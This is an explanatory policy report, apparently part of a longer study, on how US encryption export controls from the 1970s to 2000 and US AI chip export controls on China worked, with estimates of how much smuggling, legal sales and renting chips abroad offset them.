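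Inspection explains only part of the difference between the treaties. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, which are hard to hide and easy to weigh. Pathogens multiply, so a government can destroy its stock and keep the ability to replace it. From 1986, Soviet leaders discussed destroying the biological stockpile and keeping the rest of the programme, which inspectors who only counted weapons would have missed.

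The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when the two countries with the largest stockpiles no longer much wanted them. Governments accept inspectors more readily when they have already decided to give up a weapon, which makes inspection look more effective than it is. Russia, for example, let inspectors watch it destroy its chemical weapons for about 15 years while keeping its military biological laboratories closed.

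## US export controls on encryption, from the 1970s to 2000

Until late 1996, the US government also controlled most encryption products as arms exports. They were on the Munitions List, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. The controls served the National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted to remain able to decipher the foreign communications it intercepted.

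Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer, the key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the method can still try every key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, 65,536 times as many. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours using 250 computers that together tested 100 billion keys an hour (Denning 1997, *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*). At that speed, the average search would take 5.5 hours for a 40-bit key and 41 years for a 56-bit key.

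According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government some influence over commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose much of their access to communications in the long run. The controls therefore worked if they kept strong encryption from the NSA's targets for some years, even though foreigners eventually got it.

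### Pressure on researchers

The dispute over encryption research came before the one over products. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. The next year Hellman and two of his students were due to present further work at a symposium of the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. The society received a letter warning that the talks might break the law on arms exports.

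Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead in October 1977. Professors presented some of the students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities, and the government took no action.

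In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It sent a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Protests and press coverage followed, and the office withdrew Davida's order after about two months and the engineers' order within the year.

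The NSA also tried to influence grants. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, had agreed to let the NSA review proposals on cryptography. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work. The NSF funded both anyway. It required Adleman to let the NSF review any potentially classifiable results and to hold back publication for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording, and his grant did not come through until September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.

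According to The Encryption Compendium, the NSA had also failed to get a law limiting publication. It settled for voluntary review, in which authors could send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal and were free to ignore its advice. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) reported that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it. The NSA reviewed about 46 papers according to Wallerstein, and 25 by 1982 according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. It raised concerns about only two of the 46 and resolved both with the authors.

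This pressure delayed a few projects and is not known to have stopped any. It also came too late for the most important results. Diffie and Hellman had already published their paper, and Rivest, Adleman and Adi Shamir had already published the RSA method, which made public-key cryptography practical. The NSA worried that voluntary review might miss a future "blockbuster" paper, but it had already missed these two. Nobody counted the students who chose a safer subject or the results that authors kept to themselves, so the full effect could be larger than these cases suggest. Conditions for review were also unusually good. Wallerstein notes that the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the reviewing agency understood the work.

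### Key limits on exported products

Export licensing affected far more people. In 1992 the government and software publishers agreed on an easier export route for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's committee found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. But it suited the NSA, which, according to Denning, estimated that a $30 million supercomputer could find a 40-bit key in ten minutes but would need about 15 months to find a 56-bit key.

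The government later offered to loosen the limits for companies that built in key recovery, an arrangement in which a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* and *Encryption Export Controls*, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

| Date | What companies could export fairly easily |
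|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the maker promised to develop key recovery; any length with key recovery |
| Late 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise; 128-bit keys and longer for banks, medical bodies and online merchants in approved countries |
| January 2000 | Any key length for most customers, after a technical review |

The limits lagged behind computing power. In January 1996, an MIT student needed eight days to find a 40-bit key on a single $83,000 computer. A year later, Goldberg did it in hours. By early 1999, a network of nearly 100,000 computers had found a 56-bit key in just over 22 hours.

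Large American companies mostly responded to the export rules by weakening their products, which left Americans with weaker encryption even though the government did not limit its use at home. The companies could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but two versions cost more to sell and support, and about half of their sales were abroad. Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, sold Americans a boxed version with 128-bit keys and put a 40-bit version on the internet for foreigners to download. Most Americans downloaded the weak one too, because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which Americans could replace but often would not.

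Many small security firms gave up their foreign customers because buyers wanted strong encryption and the firms could not afford to make a second, weaker version for export.

### Counting foreign products

Critics argued that the controls were pointless because foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. Their best-known evidence was a George Washington University study, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999). It identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US, up from 656 about eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits.

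Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. That is a reason to be cautious about its framing, but the products were real and the report listed them. The count doesn't measure how many of the products resulted from the controls. Foreign companies would have written encryption software without them, because the internet was growing and their customers wanted it. Hoffman and colleagues found the additional 149 products in three weeks of searching. A longer search would have found more, so the size of the increase partly reflects how hard they looked.

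Earlier rounds of the same survey also counted American products, and those counts make the growth abroad look less like displacement. Denning gives 823 American and 570 foreign products for December 1996, and 963 and 656 a year later. The American count grew by 17% and the foreign count by 15%, so the US share stayed at about 59%. If the controls were driving production abroad, they were doing so too slowly to show up in that year. The 1999 survey did not recount American products, so the 23% rise it found in foreign products cannot be compared with American growth.

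A product count also gives a browser with millions of users the same weight as a program that hardly anyone installs. Sales would be better evidence, and the critics' strongest example was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. Brokat sold software that gave bank customers 128-bit encryption even if they used an American browser limited to 40-bit encryption. A 1998 report by a subcommittee advising the president, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, put Brokat's share of the European internet banking market at 50%. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of the company's revenue, but it had led to the rest.

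American rules helped create that opening by exempting software made only for banking but not the ordinary browsers that banks' customers used. This leakage was fairly harmless to the NSA, since the government already accepted that banks should have strong encryption. American software companies bore most of the loss. One firm's success in one niche does not show how many other buyers switched.

Other evidence also suggests that the controls pushed customers and work abroad. In January 1999 an Indian defence research agency warned that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on, and the official body it wrote to said it might require Indian financial institutions to buy Indian security software. Foreign firms mentioned the American limits in their advertising, and one British company called the export versions "crippled". Some American companies relocated work legally. Sun and RSA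 Data Security, among others, bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. RSA also announced a partnership with the Chinese government to develop new encryption software in China.

### Strong encryption abroad, weak encryption by default

In January 1996, however, the Commerce Department and the NSA released the government's own study of the market. According to the press release, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products Containing Encryption*, American software still dominated world markets, and strong export controls in the US and other major countries were slowing the growth of the international encryption market.

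According to the study's executive summary, circulated by Banisar (1996) in *EPIC*, about 75% of the general-purpose software on sale abroad, such as word processors and databases, was American. So was every general-purpose product with encryption that the Commerce Department found. Foreign makers competed mainly in specialised security products, which buyers usually had to order directly from the manufacturer. The NSA obtained 28 of these products from ten countries and found that some were less secure than advertised.

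The study did find signs of lost business. Sources in 14 countries said the controls limited American market share, while sources in seven reported little or no effect. Sources in Switzerland, Denmark and the UK blamed the controls for a fall in the American share. But most of the companies that answered could not or would not quantify their losses, and only one could give specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale because the government had refused a licence.

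The NSA had as much interest in defending the controls as industry had in attacking them, and it cut large parts of the published report. Still, both sides could be right about the facts, since strong foreign products existed but most people did not use them. The National Research Council's committee, which included people from law, intelligence and computer science, reached much the same view. It judged that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide, because few foreign companies built encryption into everyday programs. A separate security program was less convenient, and someone had to decide to install it.

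The foreign programs were not always good. The committee read the brochures and manuals for several and found that one British product accepted a one-character key, but the committee had no reason to think that American security programs were better on average.

Low demand could explain much of the same pattern. In a December 1996 survey cited by Denning, only 10% of about 650,000 public websites offered encrypted connections. Americans were free to use strong encryption but mostly did not. Even FBI headquarters encountered encryption in only 2% of its computer evidence cases in 1994 and 5–6% in 1996.

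A simple comparison with the US would understate the effect of the controls abroad. Americans faced no limit on using encryption, but the controls had also weakened the software they used. The committee thought that the controls and a lack of concern about security had probably both held encryption back, and it did not try to separate their effects.

### How long the delay lasted

US export rules delayed strong encryption by roughly four years for foreign users who relied on what was built into standard American browsers. Netscape was selling Americans a version with 128-bit encryption by February 1996, but ordinary foreign customers could not freely get it until January 2000.

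The delay was much shorter for anyone who made the effort to find strong encryption. By 1997 foreigners could install SafePassage, a foreign-made add-on that sat between a 40-bit browser and a 128-bit website and upgraded the connection. Major powers wrote their own encryption and had never depended on American exports. The controls therefore worked best against people who had not thought much about surveillance. Some of those people were probably useful intelligence targets, since officials, companies and criminals are often careless, but a group with important secrets and some technical help could evade the controls.

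Calculating a leakage rate would require knowing how many foreigners would have used strong American encryption without the controls, and how many of them obtained strong encryption elsewhere. No survey measured either number. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) stated that the controls achieved their purpose but gave no measurements. The most relevant evidence, what the NSA could read, was secret.

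### Publishing the code

The controls were weakest against people who gave encryption away. Officials could stop encryption hardware at the border, but not a file that anyone could copy over a telephone line. In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies spread over the internet to users around the world, which Denning gives as one reason PGP became widely used "despite U.S. export controls".

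The rules had not kept up with the internet. The committee could find no formal document explaining whether the exporter was the person who uploaded a program or the foreigner who downloaded it. In 1994 the State Department told one lawyer, in effect, that an American server could host a program if the name of its folder changed every few minutes and a public notice gave the current name and said that the software was for Americans and Canadians only. Foreigners who read the notice would also learn the folder's name.

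Even so, PGP, a free download, was a poor substitute for encryption built into ordinary software by default. It made strong encryption available to people determined enough to find it, install it and persuade their correspondents to do the same. Companies were also reluctant to rely on software without an established vendor.

In February 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government over the export rules. He had written an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish it, along with a program that used it, but the rules could treat both as exports that needed a licence. He argued that the licensing system violated his right to free speech. In April 1996 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and found that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counted as speech for this purpose. An appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the licensing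 rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

Bernstein's victory made the export controls harder to defend, because the government could no longer count on a court to treat a published program like a shipment of arms. But it did not settle the law nationwide. The Congressional Research Service explains that federal courts ruled both ways on such challenges, depending largely on whether they saw the code as a way to express ideas or as a working tool.

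### The end of most controls

In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would drop most of the limits, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in embargoed countries. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. In the fiscal year that ended that September, the Bureau of Export Administration approved 842 licence applications and denied nine. The number of denials may understate the effect of the remaining rules, because companies had earlier told the National Research Council that they did not apply for licences when officials warned them to expect a refusal.

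Several pressures came together in 1999, including the court ruling, industry lobbying, bills in Congress and foreign competition, and the public record does not show which mattered most. The US had already partly succeeded in getting other countries to tighten their rules. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits, which they had previously left uncontrolled. This could have reduced leakage by closing off foreign sources, but the US relaxed its own controls just over a year later, too soon to tell whether it did.

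If American controls had been the main reason for foreign encryption products, the number of those products should have fallen after 2000. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, including 546 from outside the US, and this foreign count was about a third lower than in 1999. But very few of the 1999 products were still on the list, and both surveys missed products. Schneier and colleagues attribute the fall to the internet, because the world needed fewer separate products once people could download software from anywhere. The count fell while access became easier, which is another reason not to use product counts to measure what controls achieve.

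Their survey addressed a different policy, proposals at the time to make companies build in access for the police. They argued that criminals would switch to products from countries without such a law, and gave examples of how easily encryption moves. Silent Circle, a maker of secure communications products, moved its headquarters from the US to Switzerland in 2014. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it that year, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it with their own versions. These examples show that switching is easy for people who want to, but in the 1990s most users had kept the encryption that came with their software.

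### Weak modes that outlived the rules

The export limits continued to do damage after the government dropped them. Browsers and web servers begin a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s they had to work with export versions, so developers included deliberately weak export modes. Many systems still accepted these modes 15 years after the rules changed, even though almost nobody had a reason to use them.

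In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited this, FREAK in March and Logjam in May. In both, an attacker who can tamper with a connection alters the opening exchange so that the two computers fall back on an export mode, although both support much stronger encryption. The attacker then breaks the weak key and can read the traffic. FREAK worked on connections that used RSA, and Logjam on those that used Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key.

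Logjam worked against 512-bit numbers, the maximum that the 1992 export rules had allowed for this step. (Public-key methods need much longer keys than the ones described earlier because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value.) Many servers used the same few numbers, so the researchers could do most of the calculation once, in advance, and then break individual connections in real time. They did not show how often anyone had used the attack. It also put Americans at risk, although the export rules had never been meant to limit their encryption.

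## Chip export controls on China: how much computing power they withheld

Anyone can copy an encryption program, but very few factories can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines from a handful of firms in the US, Japan and the Netherlands. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The US government has a good deal of control over who gets the chips if it can persuade or compel these companies to cooperate. It also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology.

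### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that did the arithmetic for AI just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

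A revised rule closed that gap by dropping the data-exchange test and limiting arithmetic performance alone. It took effect on 17 November 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but moves data in and out of memory faster. It runs finished models well but is poorly suited to training large ones. Each of these chips is a case of substitution, although the government had set the limits and knew which products would fit under them.

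| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First rule on advanced AI chips |
| 17 November 2023 | Tighter limits take effect and rule out the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | New controls on high-speed memory and chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Chip factories must check their customers more carefully; a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, is published |
| April 2025 | H20 sales to China need a licence and stop |
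| May 2025 | The government announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume |
| 15 January 2026 | The H200 and similar chips become eligible for licences |
| 19 November 2026 | Current rule takes effect |

The two reversals had less effect than either side expected, because Beijing had begun restricting imports itself. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, China limited them. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. Independent laboratories in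 the US must test the chips, and the US collects a 25% tariff on them as they pass through the country.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports of the H200 had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

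The rule now in force deals mainly with chips outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restricts chips for data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The January policy on H200 chips is separate, so a Chinese company can still apply to import those chips directly.

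### Legal sales

The controls withheld the computing power that Chinese buyers would have bought without them, minus what those buyers still got through legal sales and smuggling. Researchers add up different chip models by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic per second.

A reasonable estimate is that China legally imported about 700,000 H100-equivalents of computing power under the controls by the end of 2025, though the true number could easily be a few hundred thousand higher or lower. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's H20 sales to China before the April 2025 halt at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which is the minimum for legal imports. The same report implies that legal imports and Chinese-made chips together came to about 1.2 million by the end of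 2025, so legal imports alone must have been lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes most of China's computing power to domestic suppliers and foreign cloud services, which suggests that legal imports were well below that maximum. The estimate of 700,000 is the middle of the range.

H100-equivalents also understate how much the legal H20 chips helped Chinese companies run their models, because the unit measures arithmetic and ignores memory, though it is a fairer guide to training. Chinese buyers paid roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent for H20s, while the servers in the largest smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent before any black-market markup. Buyers paid more for the H20 because of its memory.

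### Smuggled chips

Analysts who studied chip smuggling in late 2023 found relatively little of it but expected larger operations to follow. Smuggling grew quickly after the limits tightened. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly a third of the computing power in China and 3% of the world's. The table compares this with estimates by ChinaTalk and by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), as Epoch AI converted them.

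| H100-equivalents smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so an error in that model could affect all three.

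Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up publicly alleged cases of missing or diverted chips, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the result to account for unnoticed cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. It gave the first method more weight in the combined figure because court documents contain specific quantities.

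The weakest part of the estimate is the scaling from detected smuggling to total smuggling. Epoch AI's middle guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. It chose these numbers partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders. For the same amount of detected smuggling, a 10% rate implies eight times as much total smuggling as an 80% rate.

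Two cases make up nearly 90% of the publicly alleged total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In the larger one, the Justice Department indicted several people at the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about half of the total. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. In the second case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may never have gone to China, and Epoch AI accounts for that possibility in its model. If none did, the publicly alleged total would fall by about 40%.

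The other prosecutions are much smaller. A plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global supports a count of 1,776 H100s that reached China. Most of the larger allegations were still unproven when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026.

Customs records provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on catching individual smugglers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, a $3 billion gap would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the middle estimate for all smuggling. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may also appear in the court cases. Still, it is hard to doubt that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled.

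The H20 halt gives a rough idea of how fast smugglers can respond. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had supplied about as much computing power per quarter, measured by arithmetic speed, but had brought in more than three times as much money. Some of the smuggling would have happened without the halt, so it did not replace the H20s one for one. But Chinese buyers who could get smuggled chips got Nvidia's newest model, the B200, instead of one designed to be weak.

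### Enforcement

American investigators can reach only part of this trade. Reselling a controlled chip is legal inside China, so the Chinese police have no reason to stop it. Investigations are also slow. In the Supermicro case, the government held up shipments to the buyer long before anyone was charged.

The Commerce Department has also chosen not to use some of its powers. It keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence, usually refused, to buy American technology. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the department was delaying the listing of more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The next month Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the department had added no Chinese company since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler told Congress that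 enforcing the existing list mattered too. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, he had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The research group C4ADS (2026) reported in September that smugglers were still getting restricted Nvidia chips into China, but there is no good estimate of the 2026 total yet. Epoch AI thinks the recent prosecutions may have reduced it.

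### How much the controls withheld

The remaining term is what Chinese buyers would have bought if the US had never imposed controls. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other affected countries had been providing about 20–25% of its data centre revenue. That share would probably have fallen anyway, because American companies have since greatly increased their spending on AI. Chinese customers may also have raised it temporarily by buying early in case the rules tightened. It seems reasonable to assume that China would have ended up with 10–20% of the world's AI computing power from foreign chips, but this range is a judgement.

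ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The table applies three possible Chinese shares to that total to estimate China's stock of chips at the end of 2025.

| H100-equivalents | China's share would have been 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases without controls | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Legal purchases | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 660,000 | 660,000 |
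| Computing power withheld | 640,000 | 1,640,000 | 2,640,000 |
| Leakage rate | 51% | 29% | 20% |

In the middle column, the controls cut legal purchases by 2.3 million H100-equivalents and smugglers replaced 660,000 of them, so leakage was 29%. Chinese companies went without about 1.6 million, more than half of what they would have bought. Leakage would be 13% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and 70% at the top.

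Demand is the most uncertain term. Raising China's assumed share from 10% to 20% changes the result by 2 million, compared with 1.3 million for the whole range of smuggling estimates and about 1 million for legal sales. The smuggling range comes from a model that others can inspect and correct, but no similar model exists for demand. Building one gets harder each year, because China's actual AI industry increasingly differs from the one that would have existed without controls.

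A leakage rate of 29% is about twice the average for carbon in the study of trade and climate policy discussed earlier. It understates Chinese companies' full response because it leaves out Huawei's chips and computing power rented abroad.

The same calculation does not work for 2026, because both Washington and Beijing are now withholding chips. If each of the ten or so licensed companies may import 100,000 H200s, Washington has approved up to a million. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong represent nearly as much computing power as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. Beijing is responsible for most of the shortfall in licensed imports. Licensed sales made up only 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue in its latest quarter, but that share is a poor measure of how strict the American rules are.

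### Shortage in China and the case that the controls failed

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its technical report on V3.2 in late 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world, compared with the leading closed models, to a smaller amount of training computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research.

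Chinese developers who blame their equipment may be making excuses for being behind their rivals, but they are also telling Washington that the controls are working, which they have no interest in doing. Prices also suggest that the controls are working. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that by late October a mainland seller's quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times as high as a year earlier. However, this was only a quote, and Beijing's import limits could explain much of the rise.

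Even so, the controls have arguably failed by their own standard. The US government wanted to keep China from getting chips that could help modernise its armed forces, and later from training advanced AI models. CNAS concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine those goals significantly. China's total number of chips may matter less than whether one capable developer can get enough. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI, a leading US developer, had at the end of 2025, so smugglers may have brought in enough for a frontier company, much of it in Nvidia's newest chips. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, compared with 6% of its capacity for running models, which suggests that smuggling supplies the capacity the US most wanted to restrict. For two years the US also let Nvidia sell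 China weakened chips designed to fall just below the limit. Epoch AI estimates that China legally received about a million chips in 2024, most of them these weakened models.

This argument is strongest if a few big developers obtained most of the smuggled chips. There is some evidence that they did not. Reporters who investigated the Chinese market in 2024 found dozens of small sellers, many with only dozens of chips each, and found that companies typically ordered 200 or 300. Chips scattered among hundreds of buyers are of little use for training one very large model. But the two biggest alleged smuggling cases involve tens of thousands of chips each, and the public evidence does not show who ended up with them.

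On the middle estimates, the AI computing power that Chinese companies had inside China at the end of 2025 was about 10% of the world total, and it would have been considerably higher without the controls. The controls therefore failed if they were meant to keep China from training advanced models at all, but they did make training slower and more expensive. Estimating how much slower requires evidence about the models themselves rather than chip counts.

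### Slowing a rival compared with reducing danger

The chip controls are unusual among the restrictions discussed so far because they are meant to keep the US ahead in an activity it wants to expand, whereas the limits on gain-of-function research were meant to reduce a dangerous one. The January 2026 rule refers to maintaining American "technological superiority" and requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers.

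The chips that Nvidia could not sell to China therefore mostly went to other buyers. Its data centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, while its legal sales to China were close to zero. If the factories were already making as many chips as they could, the 1.6 million H100-equivalents withheld from Chinese companies ended up in data centres in the US and other countries. Leakage in the middle case is 29% if a government's goal is to slow China, but it could be close to 100% if the goal is to reduce the total computing power available for frontier AI, because almost every chip was still used somewhere.

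The chip controls are good evidence that governments can restrict access to an essential physical input, even for a rich and determined buyer, and that smuggling offsets a substantial share of the restriction but not all of it. They are not evidence that restricting chips reduces dangerous AI development overall, because the US never tried to do that. They may also overstate how much smuggling would occur under a shared limit, since China might help enforce a rule it had agreed to but has no reason to enforce one aimed at it.

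## Chip export controls on China: foreign data centres, domestic chips and more efficient training

Chinese developers who cannot import enough advanced chips can rent computing power in other countries, buy chips made in China, or find ways to train models with less computing power. Renting abroad is relocation, and the other two are substitution. The middle estimate of 29% leakage for the chip controls leaves out all three.

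### Renting chips abroad

The best-documented supplier of rented chips is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that US officials also suspect of smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. In a first audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. If that is right, fewer of them went to China than the audit suggested.

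The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses a Wall Street Journal article that described large Malaysian sites, from Johor to Senawang, as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. It is harder to establish which models the companies trained there and how many chips they used.

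Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That share allows a rough guess at the number rented. On the middle estimates for the end of 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of legally imported and Chinese-made chips and 660,000 of smuggled ones. If smuggled and rented chips made up 45–50% of the total, Chinese companies were renting about 320,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents. Counting all the rented chips as displacement would raise the leakage rate from 29% to between 43% and 52%.

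This calculation applies a share from November 2026 to stocks from almost a year earlier. Even without the controls, Chinese companies with foreign customers would also have rented some capacity abroad. The true leakage rate could therefore be well outside this range, but rental was probably large enough to matter.

Renting chips was generally legal as long as neither their owner nor its ultimate parent company was based in China. US export controls applied to shipping chips, and an engineer in Hangzhou can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it across a border. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law.

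Parekh argues that the US government largely chose this arrangement, and for good reasons. One is that Washington may be able to cut off access to a chip in Malaysia but has no practical way to recover one smuggled into Shenzhen.

Some Chinese companies also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. After the US announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies disagreed with officials about whether a Chinese firm's unit in Singapore or Malaysia needed a licence. Asia Times reports that such units bought high-end Nvidia servers freely for about a year. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that these units did need licences, and a spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said this had been the requirement since 2023. Lawyers also saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s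 latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

### The November 2026 rule

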